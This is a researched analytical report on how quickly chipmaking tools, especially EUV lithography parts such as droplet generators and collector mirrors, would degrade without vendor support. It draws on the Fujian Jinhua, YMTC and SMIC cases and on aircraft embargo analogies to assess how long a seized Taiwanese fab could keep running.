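An etch tool holds the wafer in a vacuum chamber and removes material with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma also eats away the chamber. The edge ring, a circle of silicon or ceramic around the wafer, is one of the first parts to wear out. As the ring gets thinner, it distorts the plasma nearby, and chips at the edge of the wafer start to have defects long before the ring breaks. Fabs therefore replace rings on a schedule, typically after several hundred to a few thousand hours of plasma.

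Deposition chambers have the opposite problem, because the film coats the walls as well as the wafer, and flakes of it eventually fall onto the chips. Many of these tools clean themselves with a fluorine-based gas, but technicians still have to open the chamber occasionally to swap the removable shields. Both kinds of tool also need vacuum pumps, which must be rebuilt regularly because corrosive gases and powder damage them.

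The fab's own technicians or local contractors usually do the routine work. Independent companies in several countries make rings, liners and shields, which chipmakers buy to save money. A good workshop could copy most of these parts far more easily than a turbine blade. The power supplies that create the plasma, the control electronics and the electrostatic chuck that grips the wafer are much harder to copy.

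Even simple parts are a problem when a plant needs thousands of them. Suppose a plant has 500 etch chambers, each running its plasma for 4,000 hours a year, and an edge ring lasts 500 hours. The plant needs 4,000 rings a year, so a stock of 1,000 lasts three months.

### DUV lithography tools

Even the most advanced chips rely on deep ultraviolet (DUV) light for most of their layers. Modern DUV tools get this light from an excimer laser, which sends an electrical discharge through a mixture of gases thousands of times a second. The discharge slowly erodes the electrodes, and technicians have to replace the chamber that holds them after some tens of billions of pulses. At 6,000 pulses a second, a chamber that lasts 40 billion pulses would wear out after 77 days of non-stop firing. The laser stops firing between exposures, so the chamber might last about a year in a busy plant.

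Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, and Gigaphoton of Japan make most of these lasers. Having two suppliers helps an embargoed owner only if the United States or Japan stays out of the embargo.

The most advanced DUV tools also keep a film of very pure water between the lens and the wafer. Bubbles or dirt in the water ruin chips, so technicians regularly clean or replace the parts that hold the water in place. The main lens normally lasts as long as the machine, and very few companies could make another. In a DUV tool without vendor support, the laser would probably fail first, after months of use, unless an electronic fault stopped the tool sooner.

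### EUV lithography tools

An EUV tool makes its light from tin. A droplet generator melts the tin and forces it through a microscopic nozzle, producing a stream of droplets less than 30 micrometres wide. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that emits EUV light. The newest commercial tools do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and reflects it into the rest of the machine. Because air absorbs EUV light, the process happens in a near-vacuum, with a little hydrogen to slow the flying tin and carry away heat.

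The droplet generator seems to wear out first. In a 2019 presentation, *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, ASML engineer Fomenkov put its average running time in customers' plants at more than 700 hours, or about a month. Some tools also had to stop for more tin, but the model ASML introduced that year could refill while running.

The collector mirror sits close to the plasma, and tin builds up on it. The hydrogen turns some of this tin into a gas that the pumps can remove, but tin drops can also fall onto the mirror from the chamber walls. Once the mirror reflects too little light, technicians have to swap it and clean it outside the machine, according to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020). That paper and *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) explore ways to remove the tin without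 taking the mirror out. An owner without ASML's help would have good reason to study this work.

Collectors last much longer than they used to. A presentation at the 2011 EUVL Symposium gave a life of just over 16 billion pulses, and *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) put it at about 150 billion by 2018. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* (Chen) summarizes a conference talk in which ASML's Matthew Graham reported that a collector lost 10 per cent of its reflectivity over 200 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 46 days of continuous firing, but it takes longer in practice because the source pauses between exposures.

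A dirty collector mirror slows an EUV tool before stopping it. A reply to Chen's post points out that the tool can move the wafer more slowly so that each chip still gets enough light. If the mirror kept losing 10 per cent of its reflectivity every 46 days, it would reflect about two-thirds as much light as a clean one after six months of continuous firing, and 43 per cent as much after a year. The actual decline could be worse, because contamination might speed up or become too uneven to correct. A tool whose droplet generator has failed, by contrast, produces no light.

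A collector is hard to replace because it is the most expensive consumable in the light source and takes a very long time to make, according to Laser Focus World's *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography*. ASML's optical partner, Zeiss, builds the mirrors in these tools from more than 100 precisely controlled layers.

The laser that hits the tin is more dependable. Its German manufacturer, TRUMPF, claims it is available over 99 per cent of the time, but credits this partly to its own service network and supply of spare parts. An embargoed owner would therefore lose TRUMPF's support as well as ASML's. About 80 per cent of the materials and components in ASML's machines come from other companies, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers in all, according to its *Strategic report*.

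The rest of the machine can last for decades. In a presentation to investors, ASML (2024) described selling service and upgrades over a lifetime of more than 20 years. An embargoed owner could therefore have a nearly new tool that is useless because it lacks a part that lasts a month.

### Availability with ASML's support

Even with the manufacturer's full support, EUV tools took years to become reliable. Around 2012, according to Farrar, the early light sources were available 70 per cent of the time, but at a small fraction of the power that mass production needs. The newest EUV tools, called high-NA, use a wider aperture to print finer features and are now going through a similar process. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) gives the latest figures.

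| Date | What the figure covers | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Standard EUV tools (NXE:3400B) | 40% | Fomenkov |
| November 2018 | The same model | 70–80% | Fomenkov |
| November 2019 | The light source only | Over 85% | Fomenkov |
| June 2021 | EUV tools in customers' plants | 75–95% | Chen |
| July 2026 | High-NA tools | 84% | van Gerven |

All five figures come from ASML and are not fully comparable. The 2019 figure, for example, leaves out time spent on upgrades. ASML's target for the high-NA tools is 90 per cent in the last quarter of 2026 and eventually 93 per cent.

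Much of the improvement came from faster repairs. Swapping a collector took 120 hours on an early model, 50 on the next and 28 on the NXE:3400B. The model after that had a door for the job, which cut the time to under eight hours. Staff also no longer had to adjust the laser beam by hand. In these respects, the newer tools may be easier for an owner's staff to maintain, although they are more complex.

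ASML also learned by studying many machines. It is using its experience with older EUV tools to diagnose faults in the high-NA ones. Only ten high-NA tools were running in September 2026, at four customers. In 2025 ASML was still paying for research to improve the availability of EUV tools that customers already owned, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. A plant on its own would have only its own machines to learn from and, for high-NA tools, almost no other machines to take parts from.

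### Who does the maintenance

ASML has about 10,000 customer support employees for the thousands of machines in use, according to ASML's *Customer support*. An idle machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, a day's stoppage costs almost €3 million, so customers are willing to pay for engineers who are already on site.

ASML says that first-line field service engineers from its base in Chandler, Arizona, work on the machine inside the customer's plant, and a second-line engineer studies the machine's data remotely and directs the repair. If that fails, specialists in one part of the machine, such as the stage that moves the wafer, take over, and after them ASML's regional support network. The night shift passes unsolved problems to the day shift.

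Edison Alameda, a second-line engineer there, says local staff solve about 95 per cent of problems. These staff work for ASML and have its parts, software and records, so a customer's own engineers would probably solve fewer. Even 95 per cent would not be enough for long. If an EUV tool had 40 problems a year, staff on site would be unable to solve two of them, or about one every six months.

Chipmakers such as TSMC do some routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts and have access to their own machines' systems, according to a Bloomberg story in the Bangkok Post. At training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, ASML also teaches customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its products. The story does not specify which jobs the contracts cover. Replacing a droplet generator could well be routine at a plant with dozens of EUV tools, but refurbishing one probably happens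 elsewhere.

ASML's engineers also have better information than a customer's. ASML predicts failures using data from the more than 100,000 sensors and moving parts in a lithography tool. Its AI systems help with diagnosis and search its records of past faults, though ASML says EUV tools still rely heavily on human expertise. A cut-off owner could use AI models too, but it would have to train or prompt them with far fewer records.

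### How quickly a plant uses up its spares

Chipmaking tools run almost continuously, unlike fighters and airliners, which spend much of their time on the ground. By 2022, each of 51 EUV tools was exposing more than half a million wafers a year, according to *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023).

The depletion formula, (U − n)L / (nh), shows how much this matters. Take a plant with 20 tools (n) that each run 8,000 hours a year (h). It has 70 units (U) of a part that lasts 8,000 hours (L) and that nobody in the country can repair. The 50 surplus units last

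50 × 8,000 ÷ (20 × 8,000) = 2.5 years

before the number of working tools must shrink. A fighter that flies 200 hours a year would take 40 years to wear out a single such part. The table below compares 20 tools with 20 fighters, each set with 50 surplus units. All the figures are illustrative, but 700 hours is the life that Fomenkov gave for the droplet generator.

| Life of the part | 20 chipmaking tools | 20 fighters |
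|---|---|---|
| 700 hours | 11 weeks | 9 years |
| 2,000 hours | 7.5 months | 25 years |
| 8,000 hours | 2.5 years | 100 years |

The plant would need about 570 spare droplet generators to supply all 20 tools for 2.5 years. It probably has far fewer. ASML says it meets more than 99 per cent of requests for parts within 24 hours, from stores near its customers, so a chipmaker has little reason to tie up money in a large stock of its own.

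Repair would help far more than a bigger stock. If the plant could refurbish nine out of ten worn droplet generators, the same surplus of 50 would last about 2.2 years instead of 11 weeks. ASML's own 90 per cent reuse rate across its parts as a whole suggests that this is possible, at least for a company with the drawings and test equipment, but the rate for droplet generators may be lower.

Rationing works less well for a chip plant than it did for Iran, because an idle lithography tool produces nothing, while an F-14 in its shelter can still deter an enemy. If the plant ran only ten of its 20 tools, its droplet generators would last about six months, but it would lose half its lithography capacity.

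Waiting for parts is costly for the same reason. If a part fails every 700 hours and takes a day to replace, the tool is available 97 per cent of the time. If each replacement first takes 50 days to arrive through intermediaries, availability falls to 36 per cent. The plant could avoid this by ordering well ahead if it could find a seller, but other owners of EUV tools rarely sell them.

### Estimates of how long an EUV tool would run

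Bloomberg's unnamed sources said in May 2024 that EUV tools need such frequent upkeep that they "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts. In The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), Andrew Buss of the research firm IDC thought the machines would probably not last long without their manufacturers' support, and Richard Gordon, formerly of the research firm Gartner, said it was "widely thought" that running them for long without ASML's engineers on site would be difficult. The article reports that ASML confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance, like most machinery in a chip plant.

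None of these people gave an estimate in days or months. Gordon was repeating a common opinion, not reporting a test. Bloomberg's story was about plans to disable the tools if China invaded Taiwan, and anyone who wants to discourage an invasion has a reason to stress how useless the tools would be to an invader. But the published lifespans of the parts independently support the claim.

A rough estimate based on the droplet generator is that a typical tool would run for about a month with no spares and no means of repair, or about four months with three spare generators. If the owner learned to refurbish the generators, the tool could run for a year or more, with its collector getting dirtier and its output falling, until some other fault stopped it. The 700-hour figure dates from 2019, and newer droplet generators may well last longer. If they last three times as long, a tool would run for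 about three months without spares and a year with three. But a failed circuit board or a software fault could stop any single tool on the first day.

Khan and Flynn had expected a slower decline. In *Maintaining China's dependence on democracies for advanced computer chips* (2020), they argued that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped selling and servicing tools, China's existing stock would "gradually reach end of life". This is partly because they were writing about DUV lithography tools and other older equipment, since China has never been able to buy an EUV tool.

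Khan and Flynn acknowledge that their forecast assumes Chinese companies could not maintain the tools adequately over the long term. They think the large market for refurbished tools supports this assumption because it shows how hard and expensive repairs are. But the market could equally be large because companies have learned to repair the tools.

### The scarcest tools limit the plant

If half of an air force's radars fail, the fighters with working radars can still fight. In a chip plant, however, every wafer has to pass through all the main groups of tools, most of them many times, so output is limited by whichever group has the least capacity left.

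Here is an illustrative plant some time after losing vendor support:

| Tool group | Share of normal capacity left |
|---|---|
| Etch | 90% |
| Deposition | 85% |
| DUV lithography | 80% |
| Measurement | 70% |
| EUV lithography | 40% |

If the plant had no spare capacity before, it can now make 40 per cent as many wafers. Restoring all the etch, deposition, DUV and measurement tools to full working order would not increase output. If the plant lost its last EUV tools, it could no longer make any chip that needs them, but it could still use its other equipment to make older designs that need only DUV light.

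The plant's scarcest group of tools limits its output, so some tools in other groups are idle. At 40 per cent output, the plant needs only half of its working DUV tools and can strip the rest for parts or keep them in reserve. It cannot do this with the scarcest group, where every tool is in use.

A chip plant is also vulnerable to the failure of machines it has few of. It might own 30 etch tools of one type but only one or two of a specialized measuring instrument. If the only instrument of its kind breaks, wafers pile up in front of it, and within days the whole plant may have to stop or continue without checking its work.

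### Small errors multiply

A chipmaking tool can keep running without producing any usable chips. The manufacturer's specification for the NXE:3600D, a recent EUV model, allows two machines to place the same pattern no more than 1.1 nanometres apart, about the width of five silicon atoms. A tool that drifts to 3 nanometres still counts as operational under a loose definition, but many of its chips may not work.

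As at Mikron, small losses at each step multiply. For a chip with 60 critical steps, the results would be:

| Success rate at each step | Chips that work after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94% |
| 99.5% | 74% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 98% | 30% |

These numbers are also illustrative, and the number of critical steps varies from chip to chip. But a success rate of 99.9 per cent is realistic for at least one part of the process. Over several months in 2018, an ASML light source delivered the right amount of light to 99.9 per cent of the areas it exposed.

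Lower yield makes the bottleneck worse. If the plant in the earlier example makes 40 per cent as many wafers and its success rate at each step falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, it produces about 23 per cent as many working chips as before. Counting the tools that still run, as analysts counted F-14s, would miss a large part of that loss.

Drift also makes it harder to save parts. A plant that runs its edge rings for 750 hours instead of 500 needs a third fewer of them. But if the worn rings lower the success rate at each of ten etch steps from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the plant loses about 9 per cent of its good chips. A commercial fab would be unlikely to accept that loss to save on rings, but an embargoed one running out of them probably would.

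## Chinese chip plants that lost foreign support

Several Chinese chip plants have lost some of their foreign suppliers, which makes them the closest available test of how long a plant can run without such suppliers. Fujian Jinhua apparently stopped production within about five months of losing suppliers. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) lost its American suppliers in October 2022, yet by 2026 it was the world's third-largest maker of NAND flash, the chips that store data in phones and data centres.

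### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua is a state-owned company that planned to make DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. By October 2018 it had a $6 billion plant in Fujian province and about 1,000 staff. A pilot line was producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, and full production of about 60,000 was months away, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Engineers from ASML and KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, were in the plant advising Jinhua's staff on using the two companies' machines.

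On 30 October 2018 the United States put Jinhua on its Entity List, which bars companies from sending American goods and technology to listed firms without a licence. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) listed Jinhua's being close to having substantial capacity as one reason. American prosecutors also accused Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron, but a judge acquitted it in 2024.

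Staff from Applied Materials, which makes deposition and other tools, left on the day of the ban. KLA and the etch specialist Lam Research recalled their engineers too. ASML, though Dutch, also pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Many of the visiting staff left without telling their Jinhua colleagues.

Jinhua looked for equipment in Japan and South Korea, and the Beijing toolmaker Naura kept shipping to it. But Jinhua also lost UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing its manufacturing process. UMC suspended the work on 31 October, and by late January more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent had gone home, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. According to the same article, which cites the Financial Times, production was expected to halt by March 2019 because Jinhua was running out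 of imported materials.

Khan and Flynn cite Jinhua as a precedent for what export controls would do to other Chinese plants. The case shows how fast foreign engineers can leave, but it is a poor guide to how long machines last without them, because Jinhua ran short of materials and lost the people who were designing its process before most of its new tools could have worn out.

The plant later came back into use. In November 2022, Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* cited a Nikkei Asia report that engineers from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had arrived to help restart production and convert the plant to logic chips, which process data. By May 2025 Jinhua had production lines running, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. But TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, lists it as a maker of memory chips for Huawei's network. It is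 unclear which kind of chip the plant now makes, or how many. The ban seems to have set Jinhua back at least three and a half years.

### YMTC

YMTC was already producing in volume when the United States introduced much broader controls in October 2022. The new rules restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence. Han and Ke report in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA began withdrawing staff from Chinese plants on 12 October. S&P Global reports that KLA stopped servicing advanced production lines throughout China.

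YMTC also lost several of its own experts who were American citizens or green card holders, including some who had been important to its technical breakthroughs, according to Benzinga. Its longtime chief executive, Simon Yang, who holds a US passport, had stepped down before the rules came out. In December the United States added YMTC to the Entity List, according to Caixin Global (2026).

Many observers expected Yangtze Memory (YMTC) to struggle. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) said in its headline that the company's efforts to catch up "may fizzle". But a source in Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* thought YMTC could probably keep some lines running on stockpiled components.

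YMTC tried to buy all the American equipment and spare parts it could in the weeks before the cutoff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. How much it obtained is unclear. According to the article, the main difficulty was installing the new tools and parts without the manufacturers' engineers.

Chinese state-backed investors put $7 billion into YMTC, and the company began working with Chinese suppliers on replacements for parts in its Lam machines, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post. YMTC spent so much on other equipment and new components that it had to raise billions of dollars more, according to AleksandarK in *YMTC Spent 7 Billion US Dollars to Overcome US Sanctions*.

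YMTC started a secret project, named Wudangshan after a sacred mountain, to make advanced chips using only Chinese equipment. It placed large orders with Naura and asked its suppliers to remove their logos from the machines to reduce the suppliers' risk of US sanctions, the South China Morning Post reported.

The loss of American sales to YMTC seems to have been real and lasting. In November 2022 RSIS (2022), a Singapore research institute, described the break between YMTC and its American suppliers as temporary. But in 2024 Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, told investors that the company's Chinese NAND customer, "perhaps our largest customer", had been strong in 2022 and "went away in '23" (quoted in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). He was almost certainly referring to YMTC. Lam's accounts would not show parts that YMTC bought from middlemen.

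Chinese tools at first produced less advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that a new YMTC chip made with them had 70 fewer layers of memory cells than an earlier one, largely because of lower yields. If the earlier chip had 232 layers, the most YMTC had reached, the loss was about 30 per cent. YMTC still relied on ASML and Lam equipment at the time, according to Bloomberg's *YMTC Refines Chip Tech With Chinese Tools, TechInsights Says* (2024).

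YMTC recovered, and in the second quarter of 2026 it had 14 per cent of worldwide NAND shipments, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, and was mass-producing chips with 267 layers, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). Its shipments had grown 22 per cent in a year. Shipments are better evidence of the recovery than profits, because demand from AI data centres had caused a boom in NAND prices. YMTC first made a profit in 2024, though, before that boom, according to Nikkei Asia's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom*.

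### Why an unfinished plant is more exposed

The two companies differed in several ways that could explain their different outcomes:

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC |
|---|---|---|
| Start of US restrictions | October 2018 | October 2022 |
| Stage | Pilot line at 8% of planned output | Volume production |
| Warning | Little apparent preparation | Bought tools and spares beforehand |
| ASML | Left within days | Told its US staff to stop; YMTC still used its tools |
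| Manufacturing process | Depended on UMC, which left | Its own, though some key staff left |
| Outcome | Apparently stopped by March 2019, later restarted | Kept producing and grew |

How far along a plant was when it lost foreign support probably mattered a great deal. When a new tool arrives, the manufacturer's engineers assemble it, connect its gas and vacuum lines and run test wafers until it meets its specification. The plant then has to find settings for hundreds of steps, and a change to one step can disrupt the next. Until the whole sequence works, the plant has no chips to sell and little idea which step is at fault.

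An established plant has already done this, so its engineers mainly have to keep the machines as they are. They have working settings and years of records, and can compare a faulty machine with an identical one beside it.

An established plant also has more capacity to lose. If it lost 10 per cent of its remaining capacity each year and replaced none of it, it would still have 66 per cent after four years. Even with perfect maintenance, Jinhua would have stayed at 8 per cent of its planned output unless it could install more tools.

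YMTC still had to install new machines without American help, but this was easier because it had a working plant to learn from, while Jinhua had only a pilot line. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese plants often set up a domestic machine next to a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's readings to adjust the domestic one.

YMTC also benefited from making NAND flash memory. NAND makers increase storage mainly by stacking more layers, which depends heavily on etching and deposition, the steps where China's toolmakers are strongest. They do not need EUV lithography. A plant that makes advanced AI processors relies much more on lithography, so YMTC's success is weaker evidence of how such a plant would cope.

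### SMIC's advanced chips

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the US Entity List since December 2020 and has never been able to buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool. It still makes 7 nm-class chips, including Huawei's phone processors and Ascend 910B AI chip, using deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools.

The best DUV tools can print lines no narrower than about 36 nm in one exposure, and a 7 nm-class chip needs lines of roughly 20 nm. SMIC therefore has to build up the finest patterns in several stages, with extra deposition and etching in between. A layer that takes four exposures instead of one uses four times as much lithography time, and each exposure is another chance to misplace the pattern. The extra exposures also cause more laser wear per chip.

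Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted in January 2024 that SMIC could not make such chips in commercially meaningful numbers. "The yield is going to kill you," he said, according to Fortune (2024). Patel and colleagues report that by October 2024 SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers for the Ascend 910B. They also mention rumours of poor yields, and think the plants would lose money without subsidies. Wennink may therefore have been right about the economics, but the Chinese government was willing to subsidise production.

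SMIC has since improved its process. The research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone in late 2025 and found a processor made with "China’s most advanced domestic semiconductor manufacturing to date", according to Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

SMIC used a lot of foreign equipment, some of which may have arrived after the controls began. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings connected by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them automatically. One building is on the Entity List. The other officially makes only older kinds of chip and could import most foreign tools. If SMIC processes wafers from the restricted building on tools in the other one, it has not really lost its foreign suppliers.

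### How much foreign support remained

American export rules cover American-made tools and foreign tools with enough American content, and they bar Americans from servicing restricted equipment. The Netherlands and Japan broadly matched the American limits on types of tool, but as of late 2024 they had not copied the list of banned companies. A Dutch or Japanese supplier could still deliver certain advanced tools to a plant that the American supplier Lam had to leave.

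American companies also had a way around the rules. According to Patel and colleagues, Lam could not send one type of advanced etch chamber to China from its American factories, but could legally sell it from Malaysia if no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to many more foreign-made tools, but exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands.

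Since 2023 the Dutch government has required ASML to get a licence to export its newest DUV tools to China, and since September 2024 it has also required one for two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. The government can refuse these licences, but the rules do not completely ban supplying or supporting ASML's machines in China.

Chinese companies also had years to stockpile. China imported almost $40 billion of chipmaking machinery in 2023, up 14 per cent, while its total imports fell by 5.5 per cent, according to Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*. Patel and colleagues estimated that plants linked to Huawei would spend another $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024. American companies supplied more than half of the equipment that SMIC, the memory maker CXMT and the Huawei-linked plants were buying.

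In April 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA to block shipments of tools and materials to two plants run by Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) describes the ban as immediate. Hua Hong was reportedly developing a 7 nm process. If Jinhua and YMTC are a good guide, the letters will harm that unfinished process more than the lines Hua Hong has been running for years.

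A complete cutoff would be much more serious. Patel and colleagues argued in 2024 that the United States could claim control over any tool with even a little American content, and so block Dutch and Japanese support too. They expected this to leave existing Chinese plants "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". That is much faster than the gradual decline Khan and Flynn expected.

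Six months is plausible for a plant with few spares, since many consumables last only weeks or months. It seems too pessimistic for a plant like YMTC, which has large Chinese suppliers and has had years to build up stocks. But neither forecast has been properly tested, because no Chinese plant in volume production has lost American, Dutch and Japanese support all at once.

### Chinese tools, parts and repairs

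China has a large stock of foreign machines that could supply spare parts. In late 2023 ASML put its installed base there at close to 1,400 lithography and measuring machines. If 3 per cent were retired each year, about 40 would become available for parts, though a part from a 20-year-old machine may not fit a recent one.

Most of the sellers who supplied Russia with parts for old ASML tools were Chinese, so a trade in these parts already exists. But selling second-hand parts is much easier than rebuilding a laser or correcting a lens, and there is little public evidence of how well independent Chinese companies can repair ASML's newer DUV tools. YMTC's work on Lam parts is better evidence of repair skills, but it involves etching rather than lithography.

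China's own toolmakers have grown quickly. In 2020 Khan and Flynn estimated that China made about 2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and they called its prospects of a fully domestic industry "bleak" for the foreseeable future. By 2025 Chinese machines made up about 35 per cent of the tools installed at plants in China, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*).

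These percentages probably describe each year's new installations. For the Chinese share of all machines in use to rise that much in a year, the total would have to grow by about 15 per cent, even if every new machine were Chinese. Older foreign machines therefore probably make up much more than 65 per cent of the equipment in use, and they still need parts.

YMTC has gone further than most in switching to Chinese equipment. Slightly more than half the equipment in its third plant, due to open in 2026, is Chinese. It wants at least 60 per cent, and possibly 70, in its fourth, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Construction of the fourth plant is due to start in 2027, and YMTC had not yet placed formal orders at the time of the report. Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools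 for new NAND fab*, describes the target as a substantial increase on YMTC's existing plants.

YMTC is also bringing its suppliers closer to its plants in Wuhan. In August 2026, 17 companies signed deals for projects near the plants worth more than 6 billion yuan (about $890 million), according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026). They include makers of components and materials, which a plant that has lost its foreign suppliers needs as much as new machines.

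The remaining 30 to 40 per cent may be the hardest to replace. Li (2026) notes in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, only Lam and Japan's Tokyo Electron could make the cryogenic etching tools needed for the tallest NAND stacks in 2024. YMTC had planned a trial line with no foreign tools for the second half of 2025, but Tom's Hardware reported that low yields were a major concern and that analysts doubted Chinese companies could yet manage without any foreign tools.

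Lithography is further behind. In 2025 SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese-made immersion DUV tool, a more advanced type that uses a film of water. Even if the test succeeded, the toolmaker would still need years to make the tool reliable enough for mass production.

### China's EUV prototype

China is also trying to build its own EUV tool. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor. Former ASML engineers helped build it by reverse engineering ASML's tools, and the team obtained parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market.

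The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Producing the light is a major achievement, but most of it never reaches the wafer. If it reflects off 11 surfaces on the way, and each reflects 70 per cent of the light, only 0.7¹¹, or about 2 per cent, gets through. If each reflects 60 per cent instead, about 0.4 per cent gets through, and exposing each wafer takes more than five times as long. The mirrors must also be smooth enough and precisely enough shaped to print a sharp image. Reuters' sources considered matching the optics that Zeiss makes for ASML a major obstacle.

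A tool for mass production also has to align each layer to within a nanometre or two and run for most of every day. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV tools did not reach the market until 2019. The Chinese team can go faster because it knows which approach works and can study finished machines. But ASML had Zeiss and hundreds of other specialized suppliers throughout those 18 years, and China has to develop many of its own.

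## How far the cases apply to a seized Taiwanese chip plant

Nobody has yet tried to run an advanced fab after capturing it in a war, so any forecast has to start from other cases. An argument from Iran and Russia would go like this:

1. Iran and Russia kept complex foreign machines operational for years without vendor support.
2. A seized Taiwanese fab would also be a collection of complex foreign machines without vendor support.
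3. China could therefore keep a seized fab operational for years.

The first premise is true, although both fleets shrank. The second is true if the manufacturers' governments impose an embargo. But the conclusion follows only if a fab shares the features that helped the aircraft last.

| Factor | Iran's F-14s | Russia's Western airliners | A seized Taiwanese fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base outside the embargo | One other owner, the US Navy | Thousands of aircraft, many in countries without sanctions | Large for most tools; for EUV, only owners likely to be on the embargo's side |
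| Hours of use | Low, apart from wartime patrols | Roughly 3,000 a year | About 8,000 a year |
| Tolerance of degraded performance | High: many flew with broken systems | Moderate: rules allow some defects | Low: errors of a few nanometres can ruin chips |
| Dependence between machines | Low | Low | High: every wafer needs every main group of tools |
| Speed of wear | Years for many parts | Years between heavy inspections | About a month to a year for key parts |
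| Local skill | Some trained technicians, many of whom left | Experienced airline mechanics | Very high, if TSMC's staff stay and cooperate |
| Enforcement | Eventually tight | Leaky | Probably tight for EUV parts, if allied governments agree |

Most of the differences would make the fab harder to keep running, but an occupier might have more local skill to draw on than Iran did. Hassan Khan said in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* that TSMC's leaders regard Taiwan as the centre of the company's internal knowledge. Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* reports that some people move between TSMC's plants in mainland China and leading Chinese chip companies. But the mainland plants have no EUV tools, so experience there would help mainly with the other machines.

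Keeping TSMC's engineers in Taiwan would not guarantee good work from them. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) argue that it is much harder to force people to do a job well than to stop them from acting. They think some staff might refuse to work or quietly sabotage equipment. Iran had this problem with its air force technicians. It would be harder to detect in a fab, because a tool deliberately left slightly out of adjustment produces the same bad chips as a worn one.

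Whether other countries enforce an embargo depends on how China takes control. Collins and Erickson imagine China holding live-fire exercises around Taiwan, then offering to buy 51 per cent of TSMC. They find it very plausible that American allies, and powerful interests in the United States, would then refuse to cut off supplies and services because their own economies would need the chips. Without an embargo, the cases of Iran and Russia would not apply. An invasion makes an embargo much more likely, though Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that governments could keep up sanctions that hurt everyone involved.

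### DUV, etch and deposition tools

The Boeing 737 is the closest comparison for most of the machines in a seized fab, because China already owns many similar tools and has companies that trade in their parts and thousands of people who operate them.

Etch and deposition tools fit the comparison best. YMTC kept producing after its American suppliers left, with help from Chinese companies that worked on replacement parts. Some of those companies also make competing tools, so an occupier could replace some whole machines. It would then have to adjust the production process to each new machine, which is slow but possible while the rest of the line is running.

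The evidence is more mixed for immersion DUV tools. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years in chip lithography, estimates that China has about 350 of ASML's immersion tools, worth more than $25 billion. These tools can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part, according to ChinaTalk's *Lithography*. Most of the spares also fit several models, which makes the fleet more useful as a source of parts.

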